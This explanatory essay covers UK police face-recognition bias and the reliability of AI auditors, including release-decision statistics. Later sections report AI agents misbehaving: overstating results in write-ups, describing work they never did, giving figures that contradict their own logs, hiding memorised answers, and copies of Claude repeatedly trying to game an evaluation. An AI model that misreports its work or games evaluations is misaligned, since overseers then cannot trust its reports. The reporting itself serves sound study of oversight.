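A false match can make someone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. Most people falsely matched belong to the same group as the person police are looking for, so the National Physical Laboratory also calculated who would top the false lists if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the top candidates, although they account for 1% of the arrests in the calculation. With equal numbers of searches for each group, they would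 be 37%. The laboratory concludes that whom police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias.

None of these rates apply directly to the national database, which is about 100 times as large as the test database, because a search of more photographs has more chances to find a lookalike. In a later test, the laboratory used the rule that a small false positive rate grows in proportion to the number of photographs. By that rule, the overall rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20% in the national database.

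The national database also has a different mix of people from the test database. If custody photographs include each group in proportion to its arrests, the national database has about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database, but more than 400 times as many of white men. False matches should then increase much more in searches for white men, so the ratio between the two groups' false match rates is probably smaller in real use than in the test, while both rates are higher.

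### The stricter threshold and its reversal

The Home Office added face search to the database in 2013 and upgraded the algorithm in 2021. According to Wilding and Boffey, Home Office tests in 2022 showed a sevenfold increase in correct matches. The same tests also showed more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in winter 2023, and police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024.

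The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to internal documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced little of use, and the council reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024. The public learned of the test more than a year later.

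The forces had a serious argument, because a missed match can leave a violent offender free. The council's documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the reversal was meant "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". The lead added that the council had reissued training and guidance so that officers would use the existing safeguards.

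Whether the stricter threshold hampered real investigations depends on how many of the lost results were correct. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of the correct matches. If police pictures score like the volunteers' pictures, nearly all the results that disappeared in 2024 were false. But a blurred still from a security camera usually scores lower against the right person than a sharp photograph does, so the stricter threshold may also have removed many correct matches.

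The forces could have settled this by checking a sample of the lost results to see how many had led to the right person. But according to Biometric Update, inspectors found in 2026 that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from face searches, and often lacked the information to evaluate them. The fall from 56% to 14% measures only how many leads police received, regardless of whether they were useful.

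The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports an over 99% chance of finding a person who is in the database "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's results, searches at a threshold of 0.85 found only 97.4% of the people who were in the database, so the police setting is probably 0.80 or lower. At 0.75, nearly four in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody.

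### The operators' checks and what regulators found

The Home Office says that no decision is based on the algorithm alone. A trained operator compares the returned photographs with the picture from the investigation and passes on a match only if it looks right. An investigating officer then reviews the match and must look for other evidence before acting. The ministry treats search results as intelligence, not evidence, and says that these safeguards were in place before the test.

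An operator can reject many false candidates, such as a person of the wrong age. But the algorithm returns the people it scores as most similar to the suspect, and people are worse at telling apart faces from groups other than their own. The laboratory left the operators' checks out of its test, so it did not measure how many false candidates they catch.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for urgent clarity. The APCC, the association of elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by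 luck than design".

By August 2026, the ICO had audited five police forces and accepted that the Home Office and the police chiefs had put mitigations in place. Its *Facial recognition in policing* lists staff training, oversight reporting, equality assessments and plans to replace the algorithm. The ICO is monitoring cases of harm from incorrect matches and reserves the right to take further action.

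*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, published by the police inspectorate HMICFRS in November 2026, calls face search a valuable tool when police use it appropriately. It says face search has reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. The inspectorate also found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match.

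Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology. A Home Office survey of 779 database users, described in Biometric Update, suggests the problem may be wider. About a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for evidence of identification, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year.

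Forces are also supposed to audit 1% of their searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more, while 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but the records are so poor that this is weak evidence that there were none. The inspectorate could not say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

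One likely case came in January 2026, when Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, over a burglary in a town 100 miles from his home. Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces* reports that a face search had matched him to video of another man of South Asian descent, who Choudhury thought looked about ten years younger. Officers held Choudhury for ten hours. He says the police have admitted that bias in the technology may have played a part.

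The force denies that the arrest was unlawful and says the search provided intelligence but did not determine the arrest. If so, the officers' own comparison of the two faces, the safeguard the Home Office relies on, also failed.

### The replacement and other algorithms

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Every correct match scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale, and no false candidate scored above 3,051. With any threshold between these scores, the algorithm made no errors for any group.

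A comparison at a similar overall error rate shows more about how the two algorithms differ. The table gives false positive identification rates with Cognitec's threshold at 0.80 and Idemia's at 2,212, far below the range in which it made no errors:

| Person searched for | Cognitec | Idemia |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
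| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

Idemia's errors were spread much more evenly, and the remaining differences at this threshold were not statistically significant. But Black women still had the highest error rate, so the result depends on keeping the threshold high.

Zero errors in 3,914 searches is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.08%. In a database 100 times as large, about 8% of searches could then return false lists. A threshold near the top of the error-free range would leave more margin, but poor pictures of the right person might fall below it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the ministry will monitor the system in use and police can change the settings as a matter of operational policy. Police could therefore lower the threshold, as they did with Cognitec's.

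In December 2025 the ministry planned to try out the replacement in early 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) says that forces can start introducing it in 2027. It calls the algorithm "without bias", a broader claim than the laboratory's finding of no differences within a range of thresholds on good photographs. It also promises a new law and an independent watchdog. Police still search with the Cognitec algorithm, at settings that the campaign group Big Brother Watch says are biased.

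Cognitec's newer products may be better as well. Police use version 5.5, whose algorithm dates from 2020, while the current version is 5.9. Cognitec says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company also says that one upgrade replaced the part of the software that finds the face in a picture. NIST's tests of algorithms from various companies found large gaps in false matches between groups for many of them, but no detectable gap for a few highly accurate ones. An algorithm from the company NEC showed no demographic variation in searches of stored photographs when the laboratory tested it in 2023, according to the police summary *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*.

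The choice of threshold also matters in live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the volunteers walking past police cameras in London. With a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, the system recognised 89% of the people on the list and gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 people who were not on it. Differences between groups were not significant at this threshold, but they were at 50, and the laboratory no longer considered the system fair at that setting.

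A good test result may not hold on another street. Essex Police, who had been using Corsight's system, ran a trial with paid actors and researchers from the University of Cambridge. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The Cambridge researchers also found that it was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The laboratory had also found a higher recognition rate for Black men (94%) than for white men (86%), but could not rule out chance.

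### What an AI auditor could have done

Discovering Cognitec's bias would not have required an AI auditor. Any tester of face recognition checks race, sex and age first, and the software ran the 7,427 searches in batches, with people stepping in for only 28 pictures. By 2022, the volunteers' photographs existed and the Home Office had signs of a difference in results between women and men. Most of the delay came before somebody commissioned the test and after police chiefs had the result.

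The laboratory's test did not establish the cause, which an AI auditor could have helped to find. It could have started with the women who repeatedly produced false matches and looked for what their pictures had in common with those of the people they matched. If it suspected a hairstyle or the lighting in custody photographs, it could have used the editing methods applied to generated faces to change one feature at a time and record whether the similarity score fell below 0.80. It could then have checked the result on unedited photographs. Police could fix a lighting problem by improving their custody cameras, but only Cognitec could fix an algorithm that had learned from too few Black women.

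An automated audit could also have used far more people. It could search with each of the 30,000 custody photographs of Black women, after a program removed other photographs of the same woman from the database. This would give much more precise error rates than 60 volunteers can, and enough data to examine smaller groups, such as Black women under 21. The auditor could repeat the searches with every new version of the software, which would have shown whether upgrading from version 5.5 reduced the bias. Wrong names in the custody records would produce some apparent false matches, so people would have to check a sample.

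All this requires access to custody photographs, the algorithm and its scores. The Home Office and the police controlled that access, so an outside group could not have run the test without their consent, even with a better auditor. An AI model could also have read the case files behind the results that disappeared in 2024 and estimated how many had pointed to the right person, but only if forces had recorded what each result led to.

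To choose the threshold, police chiefs had to weigh missed suspects against innocent people on candidate lists. They already had the laboratory's error rates when they restored the old setting. The data protection regulator could have asked them to justify that choice in 2024, but nobody had told it about the test.

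## How often the AI auditor is itself wrong

The National Physical Laboratory published standard errors for its test of the police face search, so readers could see how much chance might have affected the results. Users of an AI auditor likewise need to know how often it errs. It can report a fault that the system under test doesn't have (a false finding) or overlook a real one (a missed finding). It can also report a real fault for the wrong reason, for example by repeating something it read in training, and a correct report reached that way is no reason to trust the next one.

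The share of reported faults that are real also depends on how common faults are:

share of findings that are real = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

where

- p is the share of tested cues that the system really relies on;
- s is the share of real reliances that the auditor detects;
- f is the share of harmless cues that it wrongly reports.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor tests 100 cues, and the detector relies on 10 of them. If the auditor flags 80% of the cues the detector relies on (s) and 10% of the cues it doesn't (f), it flags 8 cues correctly and 9 wrongly. More than half of its findings are wrong, although it judged 89 of the 100 cues correctly. SAIA's benchmark can't provide a value for f, because every model in it has a planted fault.

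### An agent marked against published answers

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues studied how to grade such agents. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six problems that human researchers had already solved. For each problem, the agent had to explain how the parts of a small language model work together on one task.

Most of these parts were attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The parts that together do a given task are called a circuit. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the published account of the model GPT-2 Small, 18 heads produce the answer "Mary", and some of them, the "name movers", copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Other tasks involved acronyms, comparing numbers and remembering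 which object is in which box. The six circuits had 143 parts in total.

The agent could look up which words each head attends to and which next words the head's output favours. It could also replace a head's output with the output from a different sentence and see how the model's answer changed. After each round of results, the agent listed hypotheses and chose new experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per analysis. GPT-5 then judged the explanations by matching each one to one of the published descriptions.

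For comparison, the researchers gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and had it write its explanations in a single pass. This did about as well as the agent, and neither consistently matched the human explanations. Letting the model choose the experiments therefore brought no consistent gain on this measure. The comparison doesn't test whether experiments themselves help, because both versions had experimental results to read.

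But the measure is unreliable, partly because the human answers are doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly reported no consistent pattern would have lost marks. The grading also ignored how the agent reached its answer, so the agent got no credit for testing its ideas on new sentences, for example with companies in place of people.

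Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the "Mary and John" circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of knowing them too. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of its reports would probably not have noticed the memorisation. On other tasks, Claude could guess plausible roles without evidence.

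To see how much the explanations depended on the experiments, the group mixed the results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Accuracy fell sharply once the noise level α exceeded 0.7, for both the agent and the single-pass version, so Claude was not answering from memory alone. At lower levels accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the pattern was still readable through the noise.

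Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't need human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so heads an agent groups together should be more interchangeable than heads from different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 in the five tasks tested, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The human experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The measure checks only the grouping, so an agent could group the right heads together and still describe them wrongly.

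### What carries over to vision

Memory could mislead an auditor of vision models in the same way. A language model that audits a pedestrian detector was probably trained on text saying that detectors miss children, and could report this fault without showing that this detector has it. Planting faults gives some protection, but Li and colleagues published the full list of SAIA's planted faults in 2025, so newer models may have learned it in training.

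A tester could easily adapt the noise test to SAIA by letting it run its usual experiments but shuffling the scores among the images before returning them. No cue would then predict the score, so any reliance that SAIA reported would be a false finding. Repeating this for many detectors would give an estimate of f. If SAIA still named crosswalks as the cue for pedestrians, the tester would know the idea came from the language model's expectations.

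The doubtful answer keys are less of a problem for vision, because testers can check an explanation against a detector's scores on new images. The agent and the single pass may also not tie on vision models. SAIA beat a method that describes a model's top-scoring images without experimenting, but that method had less information than the single-pass version of Claude, which also had the results of the researchers' interventions in the model. A fair repeat for vision would give a language model a fixed set of edited images with their scores and compare its conclusion with SAIA's.

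### Expectations, small samples and wrong pictures

Li and colleagues warn that confirmation bias in SAIA's language model may limit the hypotheses it generates. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to read unclear evidence as support for it. To check how varied the hypotheses were, they measured the similarity in wording among all those SAIA produced for the same model. The average similarity was 0.073, compared with 0.094 among the descriptions of the 130 planted faults. SAIA's hypotheses were therefore varied, but they could still leave out the real cause. Its self-check on new images is the stronger remedy, although it didn't remove SAIA's weakness on reversed stereotypes.

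AI agents can also explain away results that are signs of an error. *AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that has run research projects in more than ten fields. In one project, a programming error reversed the reward in a search algorithm, so it kept exploring the worst options. When asked about the poor results, the agent attributed them to the algorithm's preference for exploration and never inspected the reward values. In robotics projects, agents recorded runs as valid even though videos showed the grippers closing on empty air. An AI agent auditing a vision model has to notice such visible errors in its own test images.

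AGON's main safeguard is a second agent that tries to refute the first agent's result. It starts without the first agent's notes and, where possible, is built on a different model. Sun and colleagues report that repeated checks of this kind fix many errors in carrying out a plan. But they list 22 kinds of failure and judge that no agent in the system can detect 10 of them. They don't report how often any of these failures occur.

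In another AGON project, an agent treated a trial of five runs as a finished result. Image audits are open to the same mistake. Suppose a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 between pictures, for reasons unrelated to the cue under test. If the auditor compares n pictures that have the cue with n that don't, chance alone gives the difference between the averages a standard deviation of

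0.15 × √(2 / n).

This is 0.21 for one picture of each kind, 0.07 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. Ten pictures of each kind would be too few to distinguish SAIA's 0.03 gap for cyclists on generated images from chance. Editing the same picture both ways reduces the number needed, because most of the unrelated variation cancels out. Trying many cues increases the risk of a chance finding, as does searching many slices for weak ones.

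The pictures may also not show what the auditor asked for. If the generator's mistakes are unrelated to anything else that affects the score, then

measured gap = true gap × (r − u),

where r is the share of "with" pictures in which the cue really appears and u is the share of "without" pictures in which it appears anyway. With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, a true gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.15, and the auditor may dismiss a real reliance. If people check a sample of the pictures, they can estimate r and u and divide the measured gap by their difference. This correction fails if the generator adds something else along with the cue, such as brighter light whenever it draws a crosswalk, and the result can then be a false finding.

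When Li and colleagues made the image generator return unrelated pictures, SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of trials. It often responded by editing real photographs instead, or by leaving out the faulty images. It missed the problem in the other 20%, even though an unrelated picture should be easy to spot. A pedestrian standing just beside a crosswalk instead of on it would be much harder to catch.

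### A monitor that mostly recognised turns

An audit of failure monitors in driving shows that a monitor can score well for the wrong reason. These monitors predict, frame by frame, when a driving model is about to make a mistake, and many read the model's internal signals. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026), Advani, Hogale and Kumar asked whether those signals add anything to what is visible from outside the model. They tested two research models. LaneSegNet draws a map of the lanes from camera images, and VAD plans a path for the car.

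The table shows the chance that a monitor rates a failed frame as riskier than a good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The monitors without internal signals used the predicted lanes for LaneSegNet, and the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command for VAD.

| Failure | Internal signals only | No internal signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes misplaced by over 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
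| VAD: path over 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path touches the road edge when the human's didn't | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD: final heading over 10° from the human driver's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |

Adding the internal signals to the visible information brought no statistically clear improvement for any of these failures, although the signals look impressive on their own. The comparison for the 2 m error is somewhat unfair, because that error is calculated from the planned path, which the outside monitor receives. The road-edge test avoids this problem because it depends on a map that the monitor does not receive, and it gave the same result.

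The heading monitor is the clearest example of getting the right answer for the wrong reason. VAD's heading is often far off in turns but rarely on straight roads, so a monitor can score well just by recognising turns. The driving command alone, such as "turn left", was enough to score 0.795. Among sharply curved paths, where most heading failures occur, every monitor performed close to chance, so even one that scored over 0.9 overall would be almost no help to an engineer trying to predict which turns VAD would get wrong.

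Advani and colleagues also report figures that let readers calculate how often a monitor errs. In 31% of frames, VAD's path was over 2 m off on average or would have caused a new collision. If the monitor without internal signals flagged the riskiest 20 of every 100 frames, about 18 flags would be right and about 14 failures would go unflagged. With only 20 flags, even a perfect monitor would miss 11 failures, so this one comes close to the best possible result.

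The study covers only two models, uses simple monitors and never has a car follow VAD's plans. Even so, if auditors with white-box access find an internal signal that predicts missed pedestrians, they should test whether it predicts them better than the detector's own scores do.

### Blind spots shared with the system under test

A second model is most useful as a check if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 5% of pedestrians and an auditor that looks at the same pictures misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of cases. In general,

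chance of a joint miss = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)),

where a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, with 0 for independent ones.

| Correlation (ρ) | Joint misses per 1,000 pedestrians | Share of the detector's misses that the auditor also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 49% |
| 0.6 | 44 | 88% |

The auditor misses 10% of all pedestrians in every row, so its overall miss rate can't reveal the problem. Even unrelated models' misses are likely to be somewhat correlated, because a person in deep shadow is hard for any model to see. Similar training data or a shared origin, like that of Waymo's driver and critic, should increase the correlation.

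Researchers have measured shared errors mostly in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so not all of this agreement comes from shared training. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

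Choosing an auditor from another company doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which allows for the fact that accurate models often agree by chance:

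k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. For the detector and the auditor, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.86. If they jointly miss 25 pedestrians per 1,000, they agree on 90% of cases, and k is (0.90 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86), or about 0.29. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. They found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

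They also tested whether language models favour similar models, by having nine judge models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. The effect was weaker but still significant after allowing for real differences in accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which has an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues similarly found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself.

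Asking several models and taking a vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. An audit could therefore send a case to a person whenever any one of several AI auditors objects. This would catch more faults than a vote, but people would have more false alarms to check.

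None of these studies reports how strongly a pedestrian detector's errors correlate with its auditor's. They also mostly measure whether two models give the same wrong answer, but two models can miss the same pedestrian while giving different wrong answers. A manufacturer could measure the overlap directly by collecting pictures in which human reviewers have confirmed that the detector missed a pedestrian and counting how many of these misses the auditor catches.

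### Research agents and their own reports

An AI auditor also has to report its results accurately. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results.

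In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and a large budget to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. When criticized, the agents added caveats but kept their original approach, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They also asked several AI review tools for feedback. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports.

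Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista* (2026) quotes Viet Nguyen, one of the human reviewers, as criticising the leap from a few failed attempts to the claim that a model's internals contain no usable signal. An AI auditor would make the same mistake if it tried a few cues and then declared a detector free of attribute reliance.

Inc. Russia reports more basic faults in a test at Carnegie Mellon University. Nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and about 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check. Most often, the systems described work they hadn't done, and some gave figures that contradicted their own logs. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine systems and ranked first, with 11 clean papers out of 15. That ranking may be right, but Goel and colleagues' results are a reason to have a different judge check it. Human scientists agreed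 with GPT-6 Astra's assessments of scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases.

Agents do better when the goal is easy to measure, although the results may not carry over to another system. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a weak model had to help train a stronger one. Nine copies of Claude closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong one's full ability, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The copies also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, and their best method brought no significant improvement on one of Anthropic's commercial models. An auditor's findings on a small or openly available detector need to be repeated on the version a company plans to release.

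These agents are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long a person would take) that its agents could complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. An investigation like SAIA's has a narrow question and quick numerical feedback, so it is closer to these tasks than to inventing a training method. SAIA's reports are also easier to check, because a program can compare every score in them with the detector's logged output.

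## What a clean audit can support in a decision to release

When SAIA reports that a detector relies on crosswalks, engineers can check the finding on new pictures. A report of no faults gives them nothing to check, so they must decide how much to trust the result. Rott Shaham and colleagues warned users of MAIA that absence of evidence from the tool "is not evidence of absence". They added that MAIA provides no formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that software meets its specification for every input in a defined range.

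They are right about proof, but a clean report can still be some evidence. How much depends on how often the auditor finds faults that exist:

chance of a fault after a clean report = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)),

where p is now the chance of a fault before the audit, and s and f are again the auditor's chances of finding a real fault and of reporting a false one.

As an invented example, suppose a system has a 30% chance of having a fault before the audit, and the auditor wrongly reports a fault in 10% of fault-free systems. If the auditor finds 80% of faults, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to 9%. If it finds only 20%, the chance falls only to 28%, and the engineers have learned almost nothing. The published tests of SAIA give some idea of how often it finds planted faults, but not of how often it would find faults in a real car's detector.

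### Zero failures in n tests

A fixed number of tests with a clear definition of failure allows a more exact statement. Suppose a detector passes n independent tests. If it fails on a share F of such tests in the long run, the chance of a clean result is (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) ≈ −3. For small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

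F ≈ 3/n.

If an audit finds no misses in 10,000 generated images, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.08% for the Idemia algorithm, which made no errors in 3,914 searches.

A limit of 0.03% is less reassuring for a large fleet. If its cars pass a million pedestrians a day, they could miss 300 of them and still be within the limit.

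The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Ten thousand images of 500 invented people are not independent tests, because a detector that finds someone in one picture will probably find them in the next. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police algorithm, repeated searches for the same women roughly doubled the standard error for Black women, the same effect as running a quarter as many searches. Clustering that strong would raise the limit for 10,000 images to about 0.12%.

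The limit of 3/n also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If an AI auditor catches a share s of failures, a clean report on n cases limits the true failure rate to 3/(s × n), so an auditor that catches half of them doubles the limit. For cases where the auditor shares the detector's blind spot, s is close to zero and the limit is too high to be useful.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, applied the rule to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need

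3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a tester would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing that the injury rate is below a limit takes less driving because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse.

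Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release, and that developers need other methods. Their conclusion is the main statistical argument for simulation and AI auditors, but it doesn't establish that either can replace the test miles developers are unable to drive.

Driving that distance no longer looks impossible, since Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But they drove those miles after release, with members of the public in and around them, so the total couldn't have informed the original decision.

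### When the tests differ from use

The 3/n limit applies to the kind of tests that the auditor ran. A tester can extend it to real use with

failure rate in use ≤ r × 3/n,

where r is the largest factor by which any kind of situation is more common in use than in the tests. If people in dark clothing make up 1% of the generated images but 10% of the people a car meets, r is at least 10, and the limit for 10,000 images rises from 0.03% to at least 0.3%. If the tests omit a situation that occurs in use, r is infinite and there is no limit at all.

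Generating more images reduces 3/n but leaves r unchanged. A hundred million generated images would give a very small limit, but it would apply only to the kinds of images the generator produces, and those would still have the same gaps.

The formula also works only if generated images are as difficult as real ones of the same kind. SAIA's crosswalk results give reason to doubt this, because the detector scored pedestrians away from crosswalks far lower in real images than in generated ones.

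An overall limit can also hide weak evidence about a small group. If 20 of the 10,000 images show wheelchair users, the detector could miss up to about 14% of wheelchair users despite a clean result. An auditor should therefore state a limit for each group that matters to the release.

An agent like SAIA, or a search for crashes in simulated traffic, picks deliberately hard tests based on earlier results. These tests are not a random sample of traffic, so the share that fail is not the failure rate in real driving, and 1,000 passes don't show that the rate is at most 3/1,000. Importance sampling can recover the rate from hard tests, but only if the tester knows how likely each disturbance is in real traffic.

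A clean result from an intensive search can be persuasive if the same search has found faults in comparable systems. A developer could run it on the new release, on an older release with a known fault, and on a copy with planted faults. If it finds the old and planted faults but nothing in the new release, the engineers have reason to believe it would have found any similar faults there.

### Every update reopens the question

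In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the RAND argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Updating the software or moving to a new city breaks this assumption.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software releases. In early 2026 its fleet was adding very roughly 15 million driverless miles a month, so a single release would have had to stay unchanged, without any fixes, for about a year and a half to complete the RAND distance.

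Automated audits let a developer rerun thousands of tests on each new version, but a test set becomes weaker evidence with repeated use. If engineers fix the failures it exposes and choose between candidate versions by their scores on it, a later clean result partly reflects tuning to that test set. An AI auditor can avoid this problem by generating new images for each release, but the audit will still miss failures in conditions that the generator doesn't depict.

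### What a safety case adds

A company can't use statistics to determine whether its tests resemble real use or whether a limit is low enough. Developers of automated vehicles deal with such questions in a safety case, which consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, the evidence for that claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports it.

For example, a company might claim that its detector finds pedestrians wherever they cross the road. Its evidence could be a clean SAIA report and miss rates on real pictures. The company would also have to report how often SAIA finds planted faults, and explain why the generated pictures represent the streets where the car will drive and why results for the tested version apply to the version it releases.

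Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, distinguishes between product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence, which shows that its staff produced those results with enough rigour and independence. An AI auditor's findings would be product evidence, and records of how people checked the auditor would be process evidence. The findings are hard to rely on without those records.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. The component is a camera-based detector of stop signs. The car's safety engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then derive requirements for the detector:

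- it must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres;
- it must avoid reporting a sign that isn't there in more than 99% of frames;
- it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins sets a minimum mean average precision of 0.90 for a sign detector across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. This score combines how well the detector finds signs, avoids false alarms and places boxes around the signs.

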